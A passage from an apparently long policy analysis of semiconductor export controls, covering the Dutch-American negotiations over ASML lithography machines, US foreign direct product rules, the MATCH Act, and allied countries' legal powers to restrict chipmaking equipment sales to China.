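A supplier's power therefore grows much faster as its control approaches 100%. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), the same economists explain that a target facing 95% control has to accept almost any terms, while at 85% it has enough of an alternative to resist. A small rival can remove much of a dominant supplier's power, at least over a medium-sized country. The figures depend on σ, which is difficult to estimate, and the formula assumes that buyers have had time to change their purchases. In a sudden shortage, they would have fewer options.

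The model is less useful for judging whether the Netherlands can put pressure on the United States, because it assumes that only a hegemon can cut off exports. In one version of their estimates, Clayton and colleagues put the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan into an "American Coalition", whose inputs Washington can withhold along with its own. That assumes the allied cooperation that Washington had to negotiate with the Dutch. In the model in *International Power* (2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the coercer gains leverage from the target's dependence on its exports, but the target can threaten to retaliate.

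The economists also explain why a hegemon might hold back from using threats. Countries that expect coercion build their own alternatives, even inefficient ones, and each departure makes the shared system less useful to the countries that remain. This can leave everyone worse off, including the hegemon. If the hegemon credibly limits its use of threats, other countries have less reason to leave, and it keeps more of its power.

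### The Dutch–American talks, 2022 to 2024

Under American pressure, the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China in 2018 and 2019. Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist, told Innovation Origins that the two governments also agreed at the time that the Dutch did not need to limit exports of older DUV machines, because they could not make the most advanced chips. Chinese foundries then began to make advanced chips with the DUV machines.

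When Washington restricted its own toolmakers' sales to China in October 2022, it needed the Dutch to do the same. Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* put ASML's share of the world market for DUV machines at 95% and concluded that the American rules would not work without the company. That November, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said Washington could not simply impose the changes "because the Americans need us too".

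The two governments reached a deal two months later, but neither published it. This table, based mainly on Dylan's account, shows how the rules developed. Overlay measures how precisely a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the layer below, and a lower figure is better.

| Date | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
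| January 2023 | Both | President Biden raises immersion machines with Prime Minister Rutte, and the two governments agree to limit exports |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Introduces licences for machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less (ASML's NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Grants licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | United States | Claims authority over machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres (including the 1970i and 1980i) if they are for advanced Chinese production |
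| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revokes licences for the 2050i and 2100i |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of the 1970i and 1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Extends its rules to ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

ASML used the time before the restrictions took full effect to sell more machines to China. It reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines there in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of immersion sales rose from 26% to 45%. In 2024, after the Dutch had revoked the licences, China accounted for 70% of immersion sales because the rules did not cover every machine or every buyer. China's purchases have more than doubled the number of DUV machines in the country since the end of 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs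 on China are well-advised*.

The Netherlands could have resisted Washington by letting ASML keep selling DUV machines to China, without threatening to cut off EUV machines and without ASML losing any sales. Although the United States had no substitute for ASML's machines, it could restrict their sale without Dutch consent by claiming jurisdiction over them under the foreign direct product rule. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* makes the related point that the Netherlands has far fewer substitutes for American markets and components than Washington has for Dutch consent.

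In another paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain how a hegemon chooses between coercing a foreign firm and coercing its government. Pressuring the firm exploits the gap between what compliance costs the firm and what it is worth to the hegemon. Pressuring the government gives up some of that advantage, but the government can then direct firms that the hegemon could not easily reach. Washington did both, starting with the Dutch government and then, in October 2023, applying its own rules directly to ASML's machines.

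### What former officials said

In 2026 Dylan, a Harvard scholar who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, published a preview of a study based on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials who took part in the talks. Dylan chose ASML as a "most likely" case because if even the strongest chokepoint outside the great powers gave its government no leverage, weaker ones probably would not either. Dylan coded the officials' answers on whether the Dutch would have restricted immersion machines on the same timeline without American pressure. Dylan also recorded which sources of Dutch leverage they named and the reasons they gave for not using the foreign direct product rule sooner.

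Dylan concluded that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure, and one former American official said that Washington was "forcing them to". Neither statement shows whether the Dutch got anything in return.

The best evidence that allies had bargaining power is that the United States restricted its own companies first. The toolmaker Lam Research lost the most. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said publicly that allies wanted the United States to have "skin in the game", and he called the October 2022 rules a down payment. The rules also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese fabs manage without EUV. IEP at Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* describes a slightly different sequence, in which Washington added etching technology only after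 Dutch companies complained. In both accounts, Dutch concerns influenced American policy.

Dylan discounts this evidence, arguing that Washington would not have adopted the rules unless it also expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking. That is probably true, but Washington may still have acted sooner or more broadly to win over the Dutch.

The delay is weaker evidence. According to Dylan, the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the months between the deal and the Dutch rules were part of the plan. The extra shipments in late 2023 were not part of it, at least from Washington's point of view, and the Dutch revoked the licences soon after the Americans learned of them. *Small state influence in high stakes games* (van Veen, 2024), a Leiden master's thesis on the same negotiations, lists foot-dragging and half-hearted implementation among the ways a small state can resist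 a large one. The licences of September 2023 look like an example. However, the volume of sales surprised the Dutch government too, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. The delay mainly benefited ASML and may not have been a deliberate Dutch tactic.

Even the American rule of October 2023 may have been useful to the Dutch, because it let them tell Beijing that Washington had left them no choice. But tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* (2024), which carried a Reuters report, says that members of parliament asked what the rule meant for Dutch sovereignty and that ASML struggled to get licences from two governments. When the Dutch took over the licensing in September 2024, their trade minister, Reinette Klever, said that she had done so for Dutch security. Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy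 With Chip Gear Export Controls* describes the move as an attempt to regain independence from Washington. But the Dutch rule copied the relevant American wording, so The Hague regained more control over issuing licences than over the policy behind them.

No former American official cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule, which is the clearest evidence against Dutch leverage. One called the rule a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances and wanted allies to cooperate voluntarily. Several thought in hindsight they should have moved faster.

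Some officials also worried that allies would design American parts out of their products. Dylan counts this separately from retaliation, but it is also a way for allies to respond to pressure, and the one Clayton and colleagues would expect. The Dutch may therefore have had a little more influence than the lack of any mention of retaliation suggests, although this kind of influence works slowly and does not depend on ASML's monopoly.

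According to IEP at Bocconi, the United States brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. If so, it was less restrained than it seemed, because it was prepared to link chips to European security, the kind of retaliation in another area that a small ally is least able to withstand.

Interviews suit this question because successful threats tend to leave no other evidence. If the Americans had softened their demands for fear of losing EUV machines, no shipment would have stopped and no rule would have recorded the reason, so only the people involved could report it. But Dylan does not give the number of interviewees, and a small group might miss an important exception. If Dylan had interviewed ten American officials chosen at random, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them had worried about retaliation even if about a quarter of all the officials involved had (0.74^10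 ≈ 0.05). However, only a few people decide such matters, so a handful of interviews could cover most of them.

Former Biden officials may also prefer to remember their restraint as loyalty to allies rather than caution. The Dutch and American accounts conflict with ASML's on whether the company took part in the talks. Wennink said in January 2023 that it had no representatives there, according to Fortune (2023), but Dylan's interviewees recalled the company and the Dutch government negotiating with the Americans together.

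The study is good evidence that a Dutch cut-off did not figure in American planning. It cannot show how Washington would have responded to a threat, because the Dutch never made one. They have not made one since. In April 2024 Washington was pressing them to stop ASML from servicing machines it had sold to China, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls* (2024). In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to argue against the MATCH Act. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* describes lobbying and a plan for more meetings. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, which had yet to pass, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

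### Taiwan and South Korea

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that countries such as Taiwan and South Korea should bargain with the United States, which needs them to beat China in AI. AI companies are buying all the advanced chips and memory they can get, so a cut-off would hurt the United States far more now than in 2022.

The same demand has raised the producers' losses, b, because American customers now provide more of their income. This matters less for a producer that could sell to someone else, as ASML probably could. Its sales rose 55% to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed its planned capacity, according to aktiencheck's *ASML Aktie* (2026). Other customers might buy the machines that China no longer could, which would reduce the harm to the Netherlands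 from giving in to Washington (H) and give it less reason to resist. Taiwan's foundries have less choice, since their largest customers are American and no other group of buyers could replace them.

Taiwan meets the replacement condition better than any other country except the Netherlands, because the United States cannot quickly move the production of advanced logic chips off the island. But Taiwan is vulnerable to retaliation because it relies on the United States to deter a Chinese attack. A serious break with Washington could do it enormous harm (r), which no plausible American loss from a chip cut-off would offset.

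The January 2026 trade agreement fits this explanation. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in chip and AI industries in the United States, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center. Taiwanese companies must invest in production in the United States to avoid some of its tariffs. Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of moving 40% of the island's chip capacity to the United States, but they have not threatened to withhold anything.

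Chips may still protect Taiwan in another way. Many Taiwanese speak of a "silicon shield", the hope that the United States will defend the island because it needs the chips. The shield requires no threat, and it works best if Taiwan is a reliable supplier. But every American factory that replaces a Taiwanese one weakens it. The Stimson Center notes that Washington's push to move production has already reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

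South Korea has less control over its product. Its companies earn two-thirds of DRAM revenue, far below the near-total control at which power rises steeply in the model by Clayton and colleagues, and American buyers can also turn to Micron. A shortage strengthens South Korea's position because Micron cannot expand fast enough to supply everyone. So far, the current shortage has brought the Korean companies higher prices, which are different from political concessions.

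South Korea is also exposed to pressure from both the United States and China. Clayton and colleagues chart the effects of losing American supplies for 14 countries, among which South Korea ranks sixth. For Chinese supplies, it ranks fifth. The figures are from 2019, before the AI boom, and measure the harm to South Korea from losing imports, not the harm to other countries from losing its memory chips.

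A joint threat from several producer countries would be stronger. Clayton and colleagues find that a state gains power by controlling several inputs, and Liu argues that coalitions of middle powers could bargain collectively in the same way. If the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea acted together, they could stop nearly all production of advanced AI chips, and Washington would have to spread its retaliation across four allies. But the four countries' interests differ, and van Veen argues that a chokepoint can isolate its owner. Other EU members do not face the same pressure over ASML and have little reason to anger China by taking a position.

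In December 2026 the European Union took a cautious position on the MATCH Act. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls and not impose them on each other. According to Politico's reporting in Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, he also asked EU trade ministers to be discreet, to avoid a backlash from Washington.

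## American jurisdiction over chips and machines made abroad

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States require a licence for a machine that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands and ships straight to China. Governments usually regulate exports from their own territory, so the Bureau of Industry and Security needs some link between the foreign product and the United States. Its regulations recognise three links: American origin, American content, and the use of American technology in production. Even then, a product needs a licence only for certain destinations, buyers or uses.

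### Origin, content and technology

An item made in the United States stays under American law wherever it goes. Cymer, in San Diego, builds light sources for ASML's immersion machines. If ASML sends one of these light sources from a Dutch warehouse to a Chinese fab as a spare part, BIS treats the shipment as a re-export and can require a licence.

An American part also keeps its status when a foreign company builds it into a larger machine, but BIS ignores small amounts. Under the de minimis rule, exporters calculate

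American share = value of controlled American content ÷ price of the foreign-made item × 100

Only controlled content counts, meaning parts that would need a licence if someone shipped them to the same destination on their own. For China the usual threshold is 25%, and for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran, it is 10%. BIS can set the threshold at zero for a particular kind of item, so that one controlled part brings the whole machine under American law, however little the part cost.

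The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can cover foreign goods even if they contain no American parts. It applies if the goods are the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if they come from a plant whose main equipment is the direct product of such software or technology. The rule has several versions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that each covers only a specific combination of items, destinations, end users or end uses.

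A chip made in Taiwan meets this test easily. Its designers use American software, and TSMC's plants run on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In 2020 BIS used the FDPR to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and in October 2022 it added versions of the rule covering advanced AI chips and supercomputers. No foundry can currently make advanced chips in volume without American equipment, so chipmakers cannot practically avoid the rule.

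### A Dutch machine, test by test

Lithography machines are a harder case. Suppose ASML builds an NXT:1980i, one of its older immersion models, in Veldhoven and sells it to a Chinese fab that makes advanced logic chips. Assume for illustration that the machine costs €60 million, of which €9 million (15%) is for controlled American parts.

| Test | Result for the NXT:1980i |
|---|---|
| American origin | Not met, because ASML builds the machine in the Netherlands |
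| De minimis rule, usual 25% threshold | Not met, because the American share is 15% |
| De minimis rule, zero threshold (October 2023) | Met until September 2024, when the Netherlands began to control this model itself |
| FDPR (December 2024), shipped from the Netherlands | Met, but BIS exempts the shipment from the licence requirement |
| FDPR (December 2024), shipped from a warehouse in South Korea | Met, and the seller needs an American licence |

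BIS based its October 2023 claim over the 1970i and 1980i on a zero threshold, but it exempted machines already on the exporting country's own control list. The American claim therefore ended when the Dutch government began controlling the machines itself in September 2024.

The December 2024 rules added two versions of the FDPR for chipmaking equipment. One covers certain advanced machines going anywhere in China or another D:5 country. The other covers a wider range of equipment, but only for companies that BIS has marked with a "Footnote 5" on its Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American goods. BIS also loosened the required link to American technology, so a foreign machine now qualifies if it contains a chip made with American technology, software or tools, as nearly every modern machine does.

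BIS then exempted exports from 33 countries. The list includes the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, Britain and most of the European Union, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The exemption rewarded governments that already had comparable controls or that Washington expected to adopt them. It also covered many close allies that make no chipmaking machines. ASML could keep shipping from Veldhoven under Dutch licences, but it could not avoid American rules by shipping from the Asian countries left off the list.

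South Korean companies got no such treatment. The same rules require a licence to export HBM to China, and BIS claims jurisdiction over Samsung's and SK hynix's memory because the companies make it with American technology.

### Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China

Samsung and SK hynix also run large memory plants in China that need a steady supply of American equipment and spare parts. Samsung makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. The American rules of October 2022 restricted equipment for advanced memory plants in China regardless of who owned them, so Washington gave the two companies a one-year authorisation to keep receiving it.

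In October 2023 BIS replaced this with validated end-user status, which let approved plants receive listed equipment indefinitely without separate licences. It withdrew that status in August 2025, with effect from the end of the year. BIS said it intended to grant licences for what the companies needed to keep their existing plants running, but not for expanding the plants or upgrading their technology. On 30 December 2025 Reuters reported that the US government had approved annual licences for 2026.

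The two companies have therefore gone from an open-ended permission to one they must renew each year. Each renewal gives the US government a chance to ask for something in return. The change also makes long-term investment in the plants risky, because a production line takes several years to pay off and the Korean companies' right to buy parts lasts only twelve months.

### What the MATCH Act would require

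The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would replace much of this discretion with a legal duty. BIS had updated its chip controls every year from 2022, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Trump administration had made no substantive update since December 2024 and had considered loosening some controls. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes the transfer of authority from the executive branch to Congress as the bill's biggest change.

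Once the bill became law, American officials would list the machines and Chinese plants it covers and start negotiating with the countries that make such machines. At the deadline, they would decide whether each country's controls had the same practical effect as the American ones. If not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's machines.

The sponsors' March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), set the deadline at 150 days. Members introduced the bill on 2 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). That day, the committee considered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which was more lenient than the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment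 of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April. For illustration, the last row of the table uses an assumed signing date of 31 December 2026.

| Provision | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Once, by up to 90 days | Once, by up to 60 days |
| Machines | All immersion DUV machines, several kinds of etching and deposition tool, and everything that already needs a licence | Existing controlled equipment, plus further lithography machines |
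| Chinese plants | Advanced plants under Chinese ownership, and all plants of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei, Chinese toolmakers and their partners | Advanced plants in China, plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that American controls already restrict, and Chinese toolmakers |
| Servicing at those plants | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |
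| Deadline if signed on 31 December 2026 | 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension | 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension |

These differences explain why some press reports give allies 150 days and others eight months. The Senate's list of machines also includes tools for making the vertical wiring in stacked memory, so the bill would affect China's HBM as well as its processors.

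The bill defines servicing broadly, to include repairs, calibration, software updates, remote diagnosis, training and advice on good maintenance practice. The Senate bill's policy of refusing licences would have amounted to a ban. The House committee text drops that policy from its main provisions, but requires officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications by the same standard as exports, which is a presumption of denial. A company could therefore be allowed to apply for a servicing licence but have little chance of getting one.

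Both texts exempt existing plants in China that belong to companies headquartered elsewhere, which protects Samsung and SK hynix from the new countrywide ban. The exemption ends if a plant passes to a Chinese owner, and it does not cover new plants. It also does not restore the companies' old status, so they would still need their existing American licences. The Senate bill's list of restricted plants includes those of any company that has a joint venture or a joint research agreement with Huawei, SMIC or a Chinese toolmaker. A Korean memory maker that tested Chinese equipment in partnership with the equipment's manufacturer could therefore lose its exemption.

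The Commerce Department could enforce the controls by claiming jurisdiction over the machines directly, or by removing the licence exemptions that allies now have, which would undo the arrangement of December 2024. It could also restrict how foreign companies use American components. In the NXT:1980i example, BIS could forbid the use of a Cymer light source in any machine bound for China, without claiming authority over the Dutch machine itself.

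The House text would give the administration less choice than the Senate bill. It requires the Commerce Department to act against any country that has not adopted matching controls. The Senate bill first requires officials to certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch could withhold that certification.

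### Progress toward the 2027 defence bill

Few export-control bills pass on their own, so the sponsors tried to attach this one to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the Senate's version included it, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips abroad. At the time, three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep all three bills. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees also called for including them.

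Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, approved them on 3 December. According to Eastland, the bills changed little, but negotiators softened the servicing provision of the MATCH Act so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. Congress could still drop the bills. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded it to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

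On the day Scott gave his approval, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a vote on a large package that would fund the government beyond 11 December and might include the defence bill. Thune said the text might be released over the weekend of 5 and 6 December, for votes the following week (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). No final text appeared to be public by 6 December, so it was unclear which deadline allies would face. Some Democrats were also demanding an end to funding for the war in Iran, a dispute unrelated to chips that could delay the whole package.

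### Supporters and opponents

The bill's sponsors want to stop Chinese companies from buying abroad what they cannot buy from American firms. The Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) presents the bill as a way to close gaps in existing controls. The bill also has a commercial purpose, because American toolmakers have lost Chinese sales that Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make. The House text forbids any waiver that would harm the technological leadership of American firms relative to those competitors. The sponsors say they prefer diplomacy, and the Senate bill calls for incentives to win allies' cooperation but provides no money for them.

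The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill very careless and unnecessary, since rules and agreements already exist, and promised a letter to Congress. *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США* (UA.News), which carried Jetten's remarks from Politico, adds that the bill could also affect ASML's German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf.

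The offer on servicing did not change the Dutch position. On 4 December the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the government still wanted to stop the bill and would consider how to counter its application if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. Accepting the offer would have meant conceding that a Dutch company needs US permission to repair machines made in the Netherlands.

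European trade ministers discussed the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, by video link on 30 November. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said the EU and its members already had effective controls. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would "have a response" if the law affected European companies. After the call, Sjoerdsma believed the Trump administration could still choose not to implement the act, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. Declining to implement it would be easier under the Senate's wording than the House's.

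China has called the bill "technological terrorism". Japan's position is less clear, because the public dispute has mostly been between Washington and the Europeans. Japanese companies have at least as much to lose as European ones. Tokyo Electron and the American company Applied Materials both earn a larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times.

The technical case for the bill depends on how much it would add to existing controls. Only about 40% of the advanced processors SMIC makes with DUV machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%, according to industry estimates in Hindustan Times. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. That suggests current controls already hold China back from newer generations. However, a company with low yields can still produce more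 chips by running more machines, and the bill would limit how many it can buy.

Some of the harm would fall on countries that have no role in the dispute. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Older kinds of memory chip would also become scarcer at a time of steep price rises.

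### ASML's Chinese revenue

Estimates of ASML's exposure to China vary partly because they measure different things. ASML's sales in China were 29.1% of its total net sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. Total net sales were €32.7 billion in 2025, so sales in China were about €9.5 billion. Press reports of "nearly a third" are closer to China's share of machine sales alone, which ASML gives in its quarterly presentations. In the first nine months of 2026, China's share was 19%, according to Hindustan Times.

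Chinese orders have declined less than the fall from 29% to about 20% suggests, because ASML's sales elsewhere have grown quickly. But the smaller share means that losing its Chinese business would harm the company less now than a year ago.

The highest estimate of sales at risk is $9 billion, from IO+. This is probably an upper limit, because it is most of what ASML sold in China in 2025. ASML also sells older, non-immersion machines there, many of them to plants that the bill does not restrict. The loss would be smaller still if Washington grants servicing licences freely.

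### Would foreign firms remove American parts?

Opponents of extraterritorial rules often argue that the rules encourage foreign companies to design American parts out of their products. Whether this makes sense for a company depends on the test it faces. Under a 25% threshold, a manufacturer whose product is 28% American can avoid the rules by replacing a few components. Under a zero threshold, it must replace every controlled component. Under the December 2024 version of the FDPR, it would also have to replace every chip made with American tools, and no supplier could provide enough substitutes.

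ASML could take some of these steps. For example, it could buy light sources for its immersion machines from Gigaphoton of Japan instead of from its own subsidiary, Cymer. But the machines would still contain chips, so they would remain subject to American law, and ASML would lose the advantages of using Cymer. A stricter rule can therefore weaken the incentive to remove American parts, because removing only some of them no longer frees a machine from American jurisdiction.

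The satellite industry offers some evidence that foreign firms respond to American export rules by removing American parts when that looks feasible, but that removing them all from a complex product is very hard. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, sold communications satellites that it advertised as free of the controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them. The company gave up the product line in 2013, after American officials concluded that some of the parts were controlled after all.

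China has made more progress in replacing foreign equipment altogether. Local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales there rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to a Bernstein estimate reported in Hindustan Times. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would accelerate this. He has an interest in saying so, and Chinese subsidies would have increased the share without any American rules, but Chinese buyers now have a reason to prefer suppliers that Washington cannot reach. By contrast, there is little sign so far that allied toolmakers are abandoning American technology.

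### The EU Blocking Statute

The European Union adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 to counter the extraterritorial reach of American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, lets them recover damages caused by those laws, and prevents European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. The annex does not include American export controls, so the European Commission would have to add the relevant provisions for the statute to cover them.

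The statute did little when the EU last relied on it. In 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, the Commission added the renewed American sanctions to the statute's annex. Large European companies, including the oil company Total, left Iran anyway, because losing access to American banks and customers would have cost them more than a European penalty. In a 2021 case about an Iranian bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, although it may have to prove that it was not obeying American law. The court also told national judges to consider whether a penalty would be disproportionate to the company's losses.

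ASML would be in an even more awkward position than Total. The Blocking Statute could forbid ASML from obeying a BIS order, but it could not make Cymer ship a light source from San Diego in violation of American law. ASML also has thousands of employees in the United States, where the government could penalise it directly. The statute could still help the Dutch government politically by showing that the EU treats the dispute as its own.

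## What producing countries can do under their own laws

Most export-control laws outside the United States began as a way to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments in Europe and Asia still take most of their control lists from forums such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that decides by consensus and includes Russia. Adding an item to the Wassenaar lists can take up to three years, and the group's founding document rules out controls directed at any one state. A government that wants to keep chipmaking machines out of China therefore needs another basis in its own law.

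Allen and Goldston (2025) compared the legal powers of American allies in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. They concluded that most allies could already restrict chipmaking equipment beyond the agreed lists, but had much narrower powers than Washington.

### Goods, buyers and uses

A licence requirement can apply to a product, a named buyer, an intended use or a service such as repair. The table shows what each law allowed in March 2025.

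| | Goods beyond the agreed lists | Named buyers | Uses of unlisted goods | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Only member states can add them | None, except through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses |
| Netherlands | Yes, including chipmaking equipment since 2023 | None, except through sanctions | Same as EU | Same as EU |
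| Japan | Yes, including chipmaking equipment since 2023 | A list focused on weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Possible since August 2024, but not yet used for chips | A list based on UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China | Its own entity list | Weapons of mass destruction | None under its export law |

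The Dutch controls rest on Article 9 of the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The article lets a member state require export licenses for goods that are not on the EU's control list, for reasons of public security or human rights. Dutch ministers call the controls country-neutral. The rules do not name China, but officials consider the destination when they review an application. The Dutch list of chipmaking equipment grew to 27 items in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*.

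Japan controls exports of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 foreign trade law, which it tightened under American pressure after US intelligence discovered in 1987 that Toshiba Machine had supplied milling machines for the Soviet submarine programme. In July 2023 it began requiring export licences for 23 types of this equipment, and in January 2025 it announced controls on 21 more items. However, Japanese officials do not presume that licence applications should be denied, and about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment still went to China in the first three quarters of 2024.

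Until August 2024, South Korea's Foreign Trade Act allowed only export controls that all members of the international export control forums had agreed to. An amendment now lets the government adopt controls agreed to by a smaller group, such as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. By March 2025, the government had not used this power for chips, and the United States had already applied its foreign direct product rule to South Korean high-bandwidth memory.

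The European Commission has acknowledged that it lacks the legal powers to adopt uniform EU-wide controls. It does not process licence applications or investigate or prosecute violations. The EU can target a particular country or company through sanctions, but all member states must agree to them. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany, too, could restrict a single country only through sanctions.

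### Repairs, cloud services and work abroad

Since October 2022 American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they handle no American goods. None of the allies has an equivalent rule for its own nationals. A Dutch or Japanese engineer can therefore do work in a Chinese fab that an American colleague would need a licence to do, as long as the job does not involve controlled equipment or technology.

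The Netherlands has some control over servicing because spare parts and software are themselves exports. Allen and Goldston mention reports that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply parts for its machines in China. ASML still had a service business there in 2026, so any refusal must have been partial.

These laws are harder to apply to cloud services, because a customer who rents AI chips over a network receives no goods and the allies' controls on services cover little beyond weapons programmes. A Japanese or Dutch company that rented computing power to an ordinary Chinese firm would probably not have needed a licence.

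Taiwan and South Korea partly fill the gap with laws that protect industrial secrets. South Korean companies need government approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies", and the government has used this law to stop transfers to China. In 2024 South Korean police arrested two former Samsung employees suspected of stealing trade secrets, reportedly worth $3.2 billion, for a Chinese chipmaker. Taiwan has its own list of core technologies. It reviews trips to China by people who work on them and restricts Taiwanese chip investment there.

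These rules work poorly when engineers stay in their own country. An institute funded by Taiwan's government reported in 2024 that the Chinese company Bitmain had hired engineers in Taiwan to work remotely on controlled AI chips. TSMC manufactured the chips and ASE packaged them, so Bitmain did not have to move any engineers to China.

### Enforcement and political will

The US Bureau of Industry and Security had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. But Alan Estevez, then the bureau's head, said in March 2024 that its data systems were inadequate. Comparable staff numbers for allied countries' agencies are hard to find, but Allen and Goldston say that Washington invests considerably more in export control. South Korea divides the work among three bodies, one each for dual-use, military and nuclear goods.

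Allen and Goldston argue that political will is a bigger problem than legal authority. Officials from allied governments told them that, after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing laws to impose restrictions they had thought would require new ones. The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls support the argument, since neither government needed a new statute. The argument is weaker for controls on work by a country's own nationals. The EU could cover that work without new legislation only by treating advanced chip production as support for weapons programmes, as Washington did in 2022. European governments have not accepted that interpretation, and a company could challenge it in court.

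Delay also made the controls less effective, because Chinese buyers stocked up on Japanese and Dutch equipment. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, and most came from those two countries.

### Taiwan's controls on chips

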